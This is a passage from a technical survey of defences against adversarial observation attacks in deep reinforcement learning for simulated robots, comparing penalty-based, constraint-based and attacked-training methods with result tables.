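where A_wc is the advantage when an attacker interferes at every later step, the states and actions are those of the unattacked policy, and α is the corrected constant of the SA bound. This inequality contains no new information. By the same exact formula as before, E[A_wc]/(1−γ) equals the performance gap itself. The inequality therefore limits the gap to 2α · E[D_TV] minus the gap, and adding the gap to both sides and halving gives back the SA bound. Making the first term smaller would even mean making the gap larger.

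Another of their results gives a better reason for the combination. It concerns how much a training update from π_k to π improves the worst-case return:

J(π^wc) − J(π_k^wc) ≥ E[A_wc(s, a)]/(1−γ) − β · E[D_TV(π, π^wc)] − γβ · E[D_TV(π, π_k)].

Here A_wc is for the old policy, the states come from that policy's episodes, the new policy chooses the actions from correct readings, and β is 2·max|A_wc|/(1−γ)². WocaR's term raises the first quantity on the right by training the actor to choose actions from correct readings that remain good under later attacks. Those choices help only if the attacker can't change them much, which the SA penalty ensures. The last term limits the size of the update, as PPO's clipping does approximately. Andam and colleagues also used these bounds to build algorithms that adjust the penalty weight during training.

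The experiments support this account. Adding the SA penalty raised the return of both RADIAL and WocaR under all three kinds of learned attack on all three robots, and WocaR's lowest return on the walker rose from 185 to 4,444. With the penalty, both methods also scored higher than Advis on HalfCheetah and the walker, though not on Hopper. The comparison that ranked Advis first had left the SA penalty out of the competing methods to isolate each method's contribution. This especially disadvantaged WocaR, because Liang and colleagues had originally included a weighted version of the penalty.

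## Setting the strength of the penalty

The penalty weight λ and the budget ε together decide where an actor ends up between ordinary training and ignoring its readings.

### How λ and ε combine

Suppose an actor balances a pole by applying a torque with mean ks at tilt s and a standard deviation of 0.5. With correct readings the best gain k is 10, and any other gain loses (k − 10)²/100 points of return, so an actor that ignores the tilt loses 1 point. The worst false reading shifts the mean torque by kε. SA-PPO's penalty is then 2k²ε², and the total loss is lowest at

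k = 10 / (1 + 200λε²).

With ε = 0.1, the gain is 8.3 for λ = 0.1, 3.3 for λ = 1 and 0.5 for λ = 10. Only the product λε² matters here, so doubling ε has the same effect as quadrupling λ.

SA-DDPG penalises the shift kε itself. With the same loss of return, the best gain is 10 − 50λε until it reaches zero. At ε = 0.1, the best gain is 5 for λ = 1 and zero for λ = 2 or more, where the actor no longer responds to the tilt. SA-PPO's gain approaches zero as λ increases but never reaches it.

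When the torque is not linear in the tilt, ε has an effect that λ can't reproduce. Take the abrupt actor from earlier, with mean torque tanh(10s), at a tilt of 0.5. With ε = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.0000007, because the mean torque is close to its limit everywhere in B(s). With ε = 0.5, B(s) includes the upright position, where the mean torque is zero, and the penalty is 2. To get the same penalty at this tilt with ε = 0.1, λ would have to be about three million times larger.

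It therefore makes sense to set ε from the sensor errors the robot has to withstand and to tune only λ. A policy trained for small errors may fail under larger ones. Andam and colleagues trained a walker with the SA penalty at ε = 0.05, and under the Robust Sarsa attack it scored 803 at that budget, 410 at 0.075 and 107 at 0.1. A policy trained for large errors may also do little better when the errors are smaller. Their HalfCheetah agent, trained at 0.15, had a nominal return of 4,903 but scored 3,796 at the full budget and only 3,941 at a third of it.

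### The weights that experimenters tried

For SA-PPO, Zhang and colleagues chose λ from six values between 0.003 and 1. For SA-DDPG, they tried values of 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 on Ant, Hopper and Walker, and values from 0.1 to 3 on Inverted Pendulum and Reacher.

The two penalties are similar in size. If the worst perturbation changes one torque by 0.1, SA-DDPG's penalty is 0.1, and SA-PPO's is 0.125 when σ is 0.2. The ranges of λ differ mainly because the return terms are on different scales. PPO implementations usually rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1, whereas DDPG maximises Q, which is measured in units of return. A walker that earns 4.5 points per step has a Q of about 450 at γ = 0.99. Multiplying every reward by ten would therefore require a λ ten times larger for SA-DDPG, but would hardly affect SA-PPO.

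Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower range for Inverted Pendulum and Reacher to their low dimensionality. That can't be the whole reason, since Reacher has 11 readings, as many as Hopper. Reacher's small rewards are probably more important, because a good episode scores about −4 in total.

They also report that a larger λ gives SA-PPO tighter certificates "at the cost of model performance", but they don't plot the trade-off. Ko, Goo and Hong (2026) tested a penalty's strength in more detail in *DAMPER*, though their aim was smooth control and they used no attacker. They added the squared distance between successive actions to TD3's loss and trained agents on each of six tasks with 20 fixed penalty weights from 0.05 to 1.

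On Ant, the simple penalty with λ = 0.75 gave a return of 5,486 and a jitter score of 1.57, compared with 4,749 and 2.04 for TD3 alone. It also beat CAPS, Grad-CAPS, ASAP, L2C2 and PAVE on both measures, although their losses are more elaborate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to those methods, because each was run with one published setting per task, while 20 settings of the simple penalty were tried. Still, the result suggests that some reported differences between penalties are due to tuning. On the walker, the weight that gave the smoothest policy cut jitter from 1.94 to 0.67 but also lowered the return from 4,596 to 4,293.

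### Raising the budget during training

Gradually raising ε in SA-PPO and SA-DDPG has partly the same effect as gradually raising λ. In the linear example, SA-PPO's penalty is proportional to ε², so halfway up the ramp it has a quarter of its final strength. Its average strength over the whole run, including the last quarter at full ε, is about half the final value.

A small ε also makes the early penalty more accurate, because the ranges from convex relaxation are tighter over a small box.

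The clearest evidence for a gradual start comes from CATS, the temporal penalty of Ahn and colleagues, although it raises λ instead of ε. On Ant, its return was much higher when λ rose gradually than when λ was at its full value from the start. Andam and colleagues also found that raising ε gradually was important for convergence when an agent trains against a learned attacker. The original code for that method did not include this step.

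### Choosing a tolerated gap instead of a weight

It is hard to know in advance how much robustness a given λ will produce. In September 2026, Andam and colleagues proposed RaC (robustness as a constraint), which asks the user for the largest acceptable performance gap and adjusts λ during training. The problem becomes

maximise J(π) subject to J(π) − J(π^wc) ≤ η·|J(π_k)|,

where π_k is the current policy and η is the tolerance. With η = 0.1, an attack may cost at most a tenth of the nominal return.

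The usual way to solve such a problem is to subtract the violation of the constraint from the objective, multiplied by a number called a Lagrange multiplier. That multiplier is λ, so ordinary regularised training is the special case in which it never changes. Since nobody can compute the gap, the algorithm uses an upper bound C(π) from the paper's unified bounds. For RaC-SA, the version based on the SA penalty, this is

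C(π) = α·E[ D_TV(π, π^wc) ] + 2α·E[ D_TV(π, π_k) ].

After each batch of episodes, the algorithm updates the weight by

λ ← max( 0, λ + ν·(C(π) − η·|J(π_k)|) ),

where ν is a learning rate. The weight rises while the estimated gap is too large and falls once it is within the tolerance. It then stays constant while the actor trains on that batch.

RaC-Radial works the same way, using the bound that includes RADIAL's loss. A third version, RaC-Mono, requires that no update lower the worst-case return, with no tolerance. It needs WocaR's second critic to estimate that return.

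#### Balancing the gradients

At γ = 0.99, with rewards of at most 1 per step, α is 20,000, so the gradient of C would overwhelm that of the return. RaC therefore rescales it and moves the actor's weights in the direction

∇J − λ·( ‖∇J‖ / ‖∇C‖ )·∇C.

With λ = 0.1, RaC always makes the penalty's part of the update a tenth as long as the return's part. In SA-PPO, the penalty's gradient shrinks as the actor becomes steadier. RaC's fixed ratio may produce steadier actors, but it may also reduce return more.

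To make the algorithm practical, Andam and colleagues also estimate the largest reward from the latest episodes, cap λ at a value between 0.05 and 1, and use no schedule for ε. They drop the second term of C and rely on PPO's clipping instead, because limiting the updates twice could make training too cautious.

#### The lost guarantee

With the full C, a policy that satisfied C(π) ≤ η·|J(π_k)| would certainly have a gap within the tolerance. Without the dropped term, Andam and colleagues can prove only that the gap is at most

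η·|J(π_k)| + 2α·E[ D_TV(π_{k+1}, π_k) ],

where π_{k+1} is the updated policy. If the two policies differ by an average total variation of just 0.01, the extra term is 400 points. With rewards between −1 and 1 no gap can exceed 200, so the guarantee is then empty.

The tolerance is also difficult to use because C is usually a huge overestimate of the gap. If the return is at most 100 and η is 0.2, the tolerated gap is at most 20 points, and C falls below that only when the average total variation is under 0.001. Zhang and colleagues' penalised walker had a certified KL divergence of 0.098, which would make C about 4,400. Even with the smallest learning rate that Andam and colleagues tried, 0.00001, λ would rise by 0.044 per batch and reach 1 within 23 batches, whereas a run of two million steps has nearly a thousand batches of 2,048 steps.

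If the code follows the published formulas, λ is therefore probably at its cap for most of training. RaC-SA would then be the SA penalty with a constant ratio between the two gradients, and the cap, which the user still has to tune, would matter more than η. The cap also keeps the actor from learning to ignore its readings, which is the easiest way to satisfy such a strict constraint.

### How robust the RaC agents were

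Andam and colleagues ran their full set of attackers against each agent. The table gives the nominal return, then the return under the strongest attack. Each RaC method is listed after the fixed-weight method closest to it.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
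| RADIAL + SA penalty | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR + SA penalty | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

RaC-SA was far more robust than the fixed SA penalty on two of the three robots. On HalfCheetah it gained 1,006 points under attack with no loss of nominal return, and on the walker it gained 3,465 points under attack but lost 6 per cent of nominal return. On Hopper it was slightly less robust and lost 36 per cent of nominal return. Training took 2.5 hours instead of 2.19, mostly because of the gradient balancing.

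The other two versions had mixed results. RaC-Radial beat the fixed combination of RADIAL and the SA penalty on Hopper and the walker but was 886 points worse on HalfCheetah. RaC-Mono was much worse than its fixed-weight counterpart on the walker. Andam and colleagues suggest that requiring steady improvement may be too weak a condition. A policy with a poor worst-case return can satisfy it without changing.

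A RaC method had the best return under attack on every robot in this comparison. On Hopper, though, Advis scored 1,569 in the same authors' other paper, above RaC-Radial's 1,487.

The next table shows the effect of the tolerance, measured only with Robust Sarsa.

| Robot and method | η = 10% | η = 20% | η = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, RaC-SA | 4,476 | 4,435 | 4,802 |
| HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial | 888 | 4,680 | 3,769 |
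| Hopper, RaC-SA | 1,057 | 1,226 | 610 |
| Hopper, RaC-Radial | 1,396 | 1,526 | 1,151 |
| Walker, RaC-SA | 4,858 | 4,564 | 1,679 |
| Walker, RaC-Radial | 4,849 | 4,783 | 3,599 |

The tightest tolerance produced the most robust agent only on the walker, and RaC-Radial performed very badly with it on HalfCheetah. Andam and colleagues recommend a tolerance of 20 per cent as the most consistent choice. In five of the six rows, 50 per cent did worse than 20 per cent, so η may affect training more than the calculation above implies. Differences between training runs could also explain much of the pattern.

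η does not predict how much of its score the trained policy will lose under attack. Under the strongest attack, the RaC-SA agent for HalfCheetah lost only 4 per cent of its score with a tolerance of 50 per cent, while the agent for the walker lost 33 per cent with a tolerance of 10 per cent. A user who needs the loss to stay below 10 per cent still has to train several agents and test them under attack.

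### Protecting the return instead

DAMPER, also from September 2026, prioritises the ordinary return. It uses the same squared temporal penalty as the sweep by Ko and colleagues, but changes how the penalty's gradient enters the actor's update.

Let g_R be the gradient of the actor's ordinary loss and g_T the gradient of the penalty. If their dot product is negative, reducing the penalty would increase the ordinary loss. DAMPER then removes the conflicting part of g_T:

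g̃_T = g_T − ( g_R·g_T / ‖g_R‖² )·g_R.

If the two gradients do not conflict, g̃_T is simply g_T. The algorithm never changes g_R. It then moves the weights against

g_R + ( ‖g_R‖ / ‖g_T‖ )·q^(1−m)·g̃_T, with q = min( ‖g_T‖/‖g_R‖, 1 ).

The user sets m between 0 and 1. Ko and colleagues call it η, but it is unrelated to RaC's tolerance. At m = 0, a penalty gradient shorter than g_R keeps its length. At m = 1, the algorithm first stretches that gradient to the length of g_R, so even a weak penalty has a strong effect.

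For an actor with two weights, where g_R = (1, 0) and g_T = (−0.3, 0.4), plain addition with λ = 1 gives (0.7, 0.4), which makes 30 per cent less progress on the ordinary loss than g_R alone. Balancing the gradients as RaC does gives (0.4, 0.8) at λ = 1 and (0.94, 0.08) at λ = 0.1. DAMPER with m = 1 gives (1, 0.8), which reduces the penalty and keeps all of the progress on the ordinary loss.

Ko and colleagues prove that a small enough step of this kind always lowers the actor's ordinary loss. The proof assumes a plain gradient step with a fixed critic and a fixed batch. It doesn't cover a whole training run, in which the critic changes and may be wrong, so the measured return can still fall. The table lists return, then jitter, for TD3.

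| Task | TD3 alone | Smoothest fixed weight | DAMPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 206 / 1.82 | 260 / 0.68 | 266 / 0.31 |
| Hopper | 3,604 / 3.06 | 3,338 / 0.71 | 3,078 / 0.24 |
| Walker | 4,596 / 1.94 | 4,293 / 0.67 | 4,275 / 0.35 |

DAMPER reduced jitter in all 12 combinations of six tasks with TD3 or SAC, and it was smoother than any of the 20 fixed weights on five of the six TD3 tasks. But the smoothest fixed weight on every task was between 0.8 and 0.95, close to the top of the range, so larger weights might have come closer to DAMPER's smoothness. SA-DDPG's weights for the same robots start at 30, although its penalty is different. DAMPER still needs tuning, because Ko and colleagues chose m separately for each task and algorithm.

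On Hopper, the return fell from 3,078 to 317 when Ko and colleagues added the stretched gradient without removing the conflicting part. This variant combines the gradients exactly as RaC would at λ = 1, so RaC's lower caps may be important. Removing the shared part of the gradients in every update, even when they agreed, made little difference on Hopper but lowered the walker's return from 4,275 to 3,525.

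The two priorities suit different purposes. Smoother control often lowers return only slightly, so it is reasonable to accept only smoothing that doesn't conflict with the task. Robustness to an attacker may require giving up a substantial amount of return. In the earlier example, the cliff path loses 4 of its 22 points under attack, while the field path returns about 20 with or without the attack. If RaC could measure the gap exactly, a tolerance of 10 per cent would rule out the cliff path as it stands, and 20 per cent would allow it. DAMPER's rule, applied to a robustness penalty, would remove any push towards the field path, because moving there lowers the nominal return.

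## Training on attacked trajectories, with and without the penalty

A robot trained with a consistency penalty never acts on false readings during training, because they enter only through the loss. The main alternative is to perturb the observations while the robot collects experience, so that the data include its stumbles, the states that follow and the lost reward. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO can learn from these attacked trajectories without an extra loss term.

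### Attacks from the start of training

In 2020 Zhang and colleagues tried the simplest version of this training with PPO. At half or all of the training steps, an attack replaced the true state with the state in B(s) that had the lowest value under the agent's critic. The table gives the nominal return, then the return under the strongest of five attacks.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Half of steps attacked | All steps attacked |
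|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 6 / 4 |
| Walker | 4,619 / 914 | −11 / −12 | −113 / −115 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 141 / 113 |

These agents did not trade nominal return for robustness. The Hopper agent trained entirely under this attack scored only 4 when tested under it, so it had learned almost nothing. Yet the attack is mild for a competent agent, since it lowered the ordinary PPO walker's score of 4,619 by just 30 points.

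The timing of the attack probably explains the difference. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* that an agent loses the feedback it learns from if attacks make the task impossible. An untrained walker falls within moments whatever it does, and it learns because some torques keep it upright slightly longer. If false readings hide its posture, the same output helps at one step and hurts at the next. The estimated advantages are then mostly noise, so PPO has no consistent signal to reinforce.

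The collapse does not always happen. When Zhang and colleagues trained PPO under a critic attack again in 2021, their Hopper agent reached a nominal return of 2,755. However, the agent became robust only to the weak attack it trained against. It scored 2,681 under the critic attack but 291 under a learned attacker, less than half of what ordinary PPO scored under such an attack.

DDPG did not do much better in the 2020 experiments. With half the steps attacked, Hopper's return under the strongest attack fell from 606 to 41, while the walker's rose slightly from 790 to 837. (The nominal returns listed for these agents are identical to ordinary DDPG's on all five tasks, which looks like a copying error.)

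### Training the attacker alongside the agent

The 2021 paper's method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), replaces the weak attack with an attacker that learns. In each round, the agent collects a batch of episodes against a fixed attacker, and PPO updates the agent. The attacker then collects a batch against the fixed agent, receiving the negative of the agent's reward, and PPO updates the attacker. The attacker starts untrained, so its first perturbations are probably closer to random noise than to a planned attack, which gives the agent some time to learn the basics.

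The agent's actor and critic both receive the false readings. Giving both the true state during training made the results worse. Learning is also harder against an attacker, and the agent sometimes needed a larger bonus for acting randomly so that it would explore enough.

A policy may be fragile because small changes in its input sharply change its network's output, or because it takes a dangerous route, as in Zhang and colleagues' small grid with traps, where no network was involved. The smoothing penalty addresses only the first cause, and they designed ATLA to address the second.

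They also gave the agent a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries a summary of past observations from step to step, because those observations help it work out the true state. If the walker's reported tilt jumps by 0.05 although the earlier readings and torques imply a steady torso, a policy with memory can discount the jump. Training passes gradients back through up to 100 steps.

The table gives the nominal return, then the return under the strongest of the six kinds of attack.

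| Method | Hopper | Walker | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| PPO with memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
| SA penalty | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
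| ATLA with memory and SA penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Giving the agent memory made little difference without an attacker in training, presumably because the readings in ordinary episodes are accurate and the agent never learns to discount false ones. Adding memory to ATLA raised the return under attack on all four robots, by 1,006 points on the walker and by 248 to 683 on the other three.

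Agents trained with ATLA, without memory or the penalty, were less robust than agents trained with the SA penalty on every robot. According to the paper's text, ATLA did better on Hopper and the walker, but the paper's results show the opposite. The difference was largest on Ant, which has 111 readings. An attacker has to discover harmful combinations of those readings by trial and error, and the agent learns to resist only the ones it meets. The penalty discourages large changes of action throughout B(s), whether or not an attacker has found the states that cause them.

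Adding the penalty to ATLA with memory raised the return under attack by 3,049 points on Ant and 2,321 on HalfCheetah, but by only 20 on the walker. It changed nominal return by at most a few hundred points. On HalfCheetah, the combination also outperformed the penalty alone by 2,525 points of nominal return and 1,778 points under attack.

The experiment doesn't isolate the attacker's contribution to this improvement, because it included no agent with memory and the penalty but no attacker. The ATLA agents also trained for 5 million steps on every robot except Ant, while the others trained for 2 million, although longer training reportedly made no difference under strong attacks. The evidence that the penalty alone isn't enough is clearer on Hopper, where no penalty weight that Zhang and colleagues tried made SA-PPO as robust as their ATLA agents. At the largest weight, 1, SA-PPO's nominal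 return fell to 1,436.

PA-ATLA simplifies the attacker's task by using the attacker from PA-AD, whose network only has to choose a target action. On Ant, that network has eight outputs to learn instead of 111. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, PA-ATLA had a higher worst return than ATLA on Ant (2,700 against 2,408) but a lower one on the other three robots. Both needed the same number of simulated steps. An attacker that learns faster therefore seems to help mainly when the robot has many readings.

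### Attacked training from stored transitions

ATLA's attacker must learn from fresh episodes against the current agent. This suits PPO but not SAC, which learns from stored transitions and updates its actor almost continuously, so the agent has changed by the time the attacker has learned from an episode.

Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* by using the agent's own critic to work out the attack. A false report ŝ matters only through the action it causes, so its value to the attacker is

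−E[ Q(s, a) ], with a drawn from π(·|ŝ).

If Q estimates the return when attacks continue, there is no need for a second critic or for extra episodes. WocaR relies on the same fact. The critic's target uses the action that the agent would take after a false report of the next state. Leaving out SAC's bonus for randomness, the actor's loss becomes

−E[ Q(s, π(ŝ)) ],

where ŝ is an attacked version of the stored state s. The SA penalty makes the action at ŝ resemble the action at s. This loss makes the action at ŝ good for a robot that is really in s, even if it differs from the usual one.

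The attacker is also less extreme than ATLA's. It doesn't always choose the worst report, but draws ŝ with probability proportional to

p(ŝ|s) · exp( −Q̄(s, ŝ)/T ),

where p is the expected distribution of sensor noise, Q̄(s, ŝ) is the average value of the actions that ŝ causes, and T is a temperature. Suppose two reports are equally likely under p and lead to values of 100 and 96. With T = 4, the attacker picks the worse one 73 per cent of the time. As T approaches zero it always picks the worse one, and at T = 2,048 it is almost indifferent. The algorithm approximates this distribution by drawing 64 random reports and weighting them. Training on HalfCheetah with T = 2,048, which is close to training on random noise, gave a higher nominal return but less robustness to strong attacks.

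With some probability, a second version uses the worst report that a gradient search can find; otherwise, it draws a report at random from B(s). That probability rises from zero to 0.8 or 1 during training, so the early attacks are mild. Nakanishi and colleagues also removed the attack from one update at a time. Removing it from the critic's update made the results more variable and the agent less robust. Removing it from the actor's update worsened performance because the actor never learned to cope with the attacks used in the critic's update.

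The June 2025 paper develops both versions under the name VALT (virtual alternative training). VALT-SOFT trains a network to produce the weighted reports, and VALT-EPS keeps the gradient search. The comparison includes a more literal version of ATLA, in which SAC trains the agent and PPO trains the attacker. The table gives the nominal return, then the lowest return under eight attacks.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker | Ant |
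|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC alone | 10,985 / −51 | 3,199 / 2,979 | 5,866 / 337 | 6,583 / −1,953 |
| SA penalty | 6,350 / 2,026 | 3,237 / 2,947 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 6,790 / 68 |
| SAC agent, PPO attacker | 7,487 / 1,823 | 3,359 / 3,198 | 3,493 / 1,343 | 6,351 / −354 |
| VALT-EPS | 6,027 / 4,647 | 3,297 / 3,212 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 6,332 / 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 5,881 / 3,584 | 3,228 / 2,986 | 5,604 / 4,981 | 6,719 / 2,757 |

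VALT also includes the SA penalty on every robot except the walker, so these results give a better idea than ATLA's of what attacked training adds to the penalty. On HalfCheetah, VALT-EPS more than doubled the worst return but lowered nominal return by 323 points. On Ant, VALT-SOFT raised the worst return from 68 to 2,757 with almost no loss of nominal return. Ordinary SAC was already robust on Hopper, so there was little to gain. On the walker, the penalty alone beat both versions of VALT. Nakanishi and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2024 and suggested that when perturbations are small, keeping the same behaviour is more stable than planning for attacks. Each figure comes from one agent over 20 episodes, and many of the spreads are above 1,000 points.

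The separate PPO attacker did worse than the penalty on three of the four robots, despite millions of extra steps. The authors suspect that convergence is difficult when two networks learn against each other, and that a softer attacker makes it easier.

A real attacker with access to VALT's critic can also use it to identify dangerous errors, because the critic has learned what happens under attack. The critic attack was the strongest of the eight against both VALT agents on Ant.

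### Attacks that leave something to learn from

A fixed attack budget ε that is harmless in one place can ruin training in another. Schott and colleagues give the example of a narrow bridge. If there is another route, the agent learns from strong attacks near the bridge to go round it, but if it has to cross, the same attacks only make the task impossible.

Their January 2026 method limits the perturbation separately in each state. Let Q_max be the best attainable return without an attack, and Q_min the best attainable against the strongest attacker. An attack may be used if it leaves an attainable return of at least

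Q_min + α·( Q_max − Q_min ),

where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose the best return on the bridge is 100 with correct readings and 20 under the strongest attack. With α = 0.6, the attack must leave at least 68 attainable. So α is the share of the gap that survives, not the share of the return.

Under this rule, if the attainable return fell in proportion to the size of the perturbation, the limit would be 40 per cent of full strength everywhere, whether the full attack lowered the return by 80 points or by 5. The limit is lower at the bridge only because small errors there already cause most of the loss.

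The choice of α also affects which route the agent prefers. When the attack is exactly at the limit, each route is worth a weighted average of its nominal and worst-case values, with weight α on the nominal one. In the earlier example of two paths home, the cliff path averages 22 points with correct readings and 18 under attack, and the field path averages 19.98 and 19.94. At α = 0.3 the cliff path is worth 19.2 and the field path 19.95, so the agent takes the field path. At α = 0.6 the cliff path is worth 20.4, so the agent takes it instead. The preference changes at about α = 0.49.

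With a neural network, the best attainable returns are unknown, so the method estimates them with critics that take the perturbation size as an input. The estimates are for a copy of the agent that slowly follows its updates. At each step, the algorithm checks 40 sizes, finds the largest that meets the limit, and draws the perturbation size at random so that 99 per cent of draws fall below that maximum. The direction of the perturbation comes from an ordinary critic attack.

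Schott and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, starting from a SAC agent trained normally for 20 million steps and training it for another 30 million under attack. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 gave good returns across the full range of test perturbations, and 0.6 was best. Agents trained with one fixed perturbation size did well mainly at that size. Drawing sizes at random made agents more broadly robust, but the agent with α = 0.6 had a higher return with correct readings and under critic attacks of every size. Under two other kinds of attack, some of the simpler agents did slightly better at particular sizes.

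The results are encouraging, but they come from one robot and three training runs per setting. The tests used the same simple attacks as training and no learned attacker. The agent could already run when the attacks began, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work on an untrained agent. The best α is also above the value at which the agent in the two-path example would choose the safer route.

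### Attacked inputs in path finding

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, from May 2026, combines training on attacked inputs with two penalties. Four agents share one PPO policy and navigate an 8×8 grid. Each sees a 5×5 window showing obstacles, other agents and the direction of its goal. One agent's wrong move can block a neighbour and hold up the whole team.

The agents collect episodes with correct observations. During the updates, the algorithm attacks 30 per cent of the observations in each batch and recomputes the old policy's probabilities on the attacked ones so that PPO's ratio isn't distorted. The agents therefore learn which move is right when an observation is false, but never see the jam that a wrong move would cause. The attacks come from a frozen copy of an ordinary PPO policy. When the source of the attacks changed along with the agents, the policy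 became almost deterministic within a few iterations and stopped exploring.

The loss also includes the SA penalty, with a budget of 0.15, and a penalty for changing the action distribution at a random neighbour within 0.08. The final policy is the version that does best under attack, rather than the one with the highest ordinary reward. A further stage, MACER, adds Gaussian noise to each observation and penalises the policy unless one action is still clearly the most common choice. The table gives the percentage of agents that reached their goals.

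| Method | No attack | Average over 21 attack settings | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 |
| Attacked inputs and both penalties | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 |
| The same, with MACER | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 |

Robustness came with almost no loss of average return here. But the only ablation concerns MACER, so we can't tell how much the attacked inputs, the SA penalty and the random neighbours each contributed. Even MACER's contribution is uncertain, because the MACER stage also added training steps, attacked more observations and encouraged more exploration.

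The gains were smaller in a follow-up test that ran a ten-step gradient attack from five random starts and kept the lowest result. At a budget of 0.2, 72.5 per cent of the PPO agents still reached their goals, compared with 79.2 per cent after attacked training and 82.5 per cent with MACER. According to the paper, PPO's 2.5 per cent came from a single gradient step at the same budget. A ten-step attack should not do so much less damage than a single step, so the gradient attacks were probably an unreliable guide to the worst case.

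### What each approach costs

The SA penalty needs no extra networks or simulated steps, but it does need a search around every state in the batch. ATLA doesn't need that search unless it is combined with the penalty, but it needs an actor and a critic for the attacker and about twice as many simulated steps. In the 2025 comparison, PPO with the penalty used 5 million steps on Hopper, the walker and HalfCheetah, and ATLA used 10 million.

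VALT used 0.5 to 1.5 million steps on the same robots, the same number as SAC with the penalty. VALT-EPS has no attacker network but runs a gradient search in both the critic and actor updates. VALT-SOFT replaces that search with one extra network. The reward-preserving method needs two extra critics and the slow copy of the agent.

Extra steps take little time in a fast simulator, but on a real robot, attacked trajectories mean real falls. A policy trained with the penalty can learn entirely from episodes with correct readings. VALT is in between, because it usually perturbs the readings for about half of the experience it collects.

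In return, attacked trajectories give the agent information about long-term consequences. The SA penalty gives the agent no reason to prefer the field path to the cliff path, whereas an agent that trains under the strongest attack learns to take the field path. This depends on the attacker's strength. If the attacker raises the chance of a swerve on the cliff path from 0.2 to only 0.3, when it could raise it to 0.6, the cliff path still returns 21 points on average and the agent keeps using it.

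## What retests show about worst-case and average return

Most of the results so far come from the papers that introduced each method, whose authors had an incentive to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Two other groups have since retrained the SA penalty, RADIAL and WocaR with PPO and tested them against learned attackers. Both groups also propose their own methods, but they have no obvious stake in how these three compare.

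### Seventeen agents per method

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* includes ordinary PPO in its comparison, so it can show how much nominal return is lost by training for robustness. It uses the official code for the robust methods and trains 17 agents per method on each robot. It tests every agent against random noise, the critic attack, MAD and Robust Sarsa, then picks the median agent based on both nominal return and return under attack. Only this agent is tested against SA-RL and PA-AD, which take much longer to run. The table gives the nominal return, then the lowest return under the six attacks.

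| Robot | PPO | SA penalty | RADIAL | WocaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,254 / 993 | 3,629 / 1,171 |
| Walker | 4,662 / 336 | 4,875 / 997 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,226 / 1,064 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,723 / 2,270 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 4,358 / 2,364 | 4,069 / 1,830 |

All three methods raised the return under attack on all four robots. The SA penalty did so with little or no loss of nominal return, which was 14 per cent above PPO's on Hopper, 5 per cent above on the walker, the same on Ant and 5 per cent below on HalfCheetah. The HalfCheetah difference is only 268 points, and with 50 episodes per agent its standard error is about 220, not counting variation between training runs.

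The other two methods reduced nominal return more. RADIAL's nominal return was 46 per cent lower than PPO's on the walker and 19 per cent lower on Ant, while WocaR's was 9 per cent lower on the walker and 24 per cent lower on Ant.

These losses don't appear to be a trade-off for extra robustness. RADIAL's walker lost 2,131 points of nominal return and gained only 90 under attack. On Ant, WocaR did worse than the SA penalty on both measures. The clearest sign of a trade-off among the three methods is on HalfCheetah, where WocaR scored 57 points lower than the SA penalty with correct readings and 827 points higher under attack.

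RADIAL's walker seems simply to have learned badly. Oikarinen and colleagues reported a nominal return of 5,252 for it, about twice as much. Too little experience can't explain the difference, because RADIAL trained for 4 million steps on this robot and the other methods for 2 million. Andam and colleagues, who rewrote RADIAL from its published formula, also got a poor walker, with a nominal return of 3,114. But RADIAL's loss may not be the cause, because when they replaced PPO with A3C, RADIAL's lowest return under Robust Sarsa rose from 543 to 1,726.

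The method used to choose the median agent weakens the 17-agent study's figures for return under attack. It did not take SA-RL or PA-AD into account, but one of these two attacks produced the lowest score for 14 of the 16 agents in the table. An agent that was typical under the other attacks may have been unusually strong or weak under these two.

They also tested Humanoid, with 17 agents per method but without the SA-RL and PA-AD attacks. The SA penalty raised nominal return from 5,227 to 6,315 and the lowest return under attack from 910 to 5,889. Both gains are close to those that Zhang and colleagues reported in 2020, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. A stronger attacker might still find a weakness.

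### How the cost of the SA penalty varies

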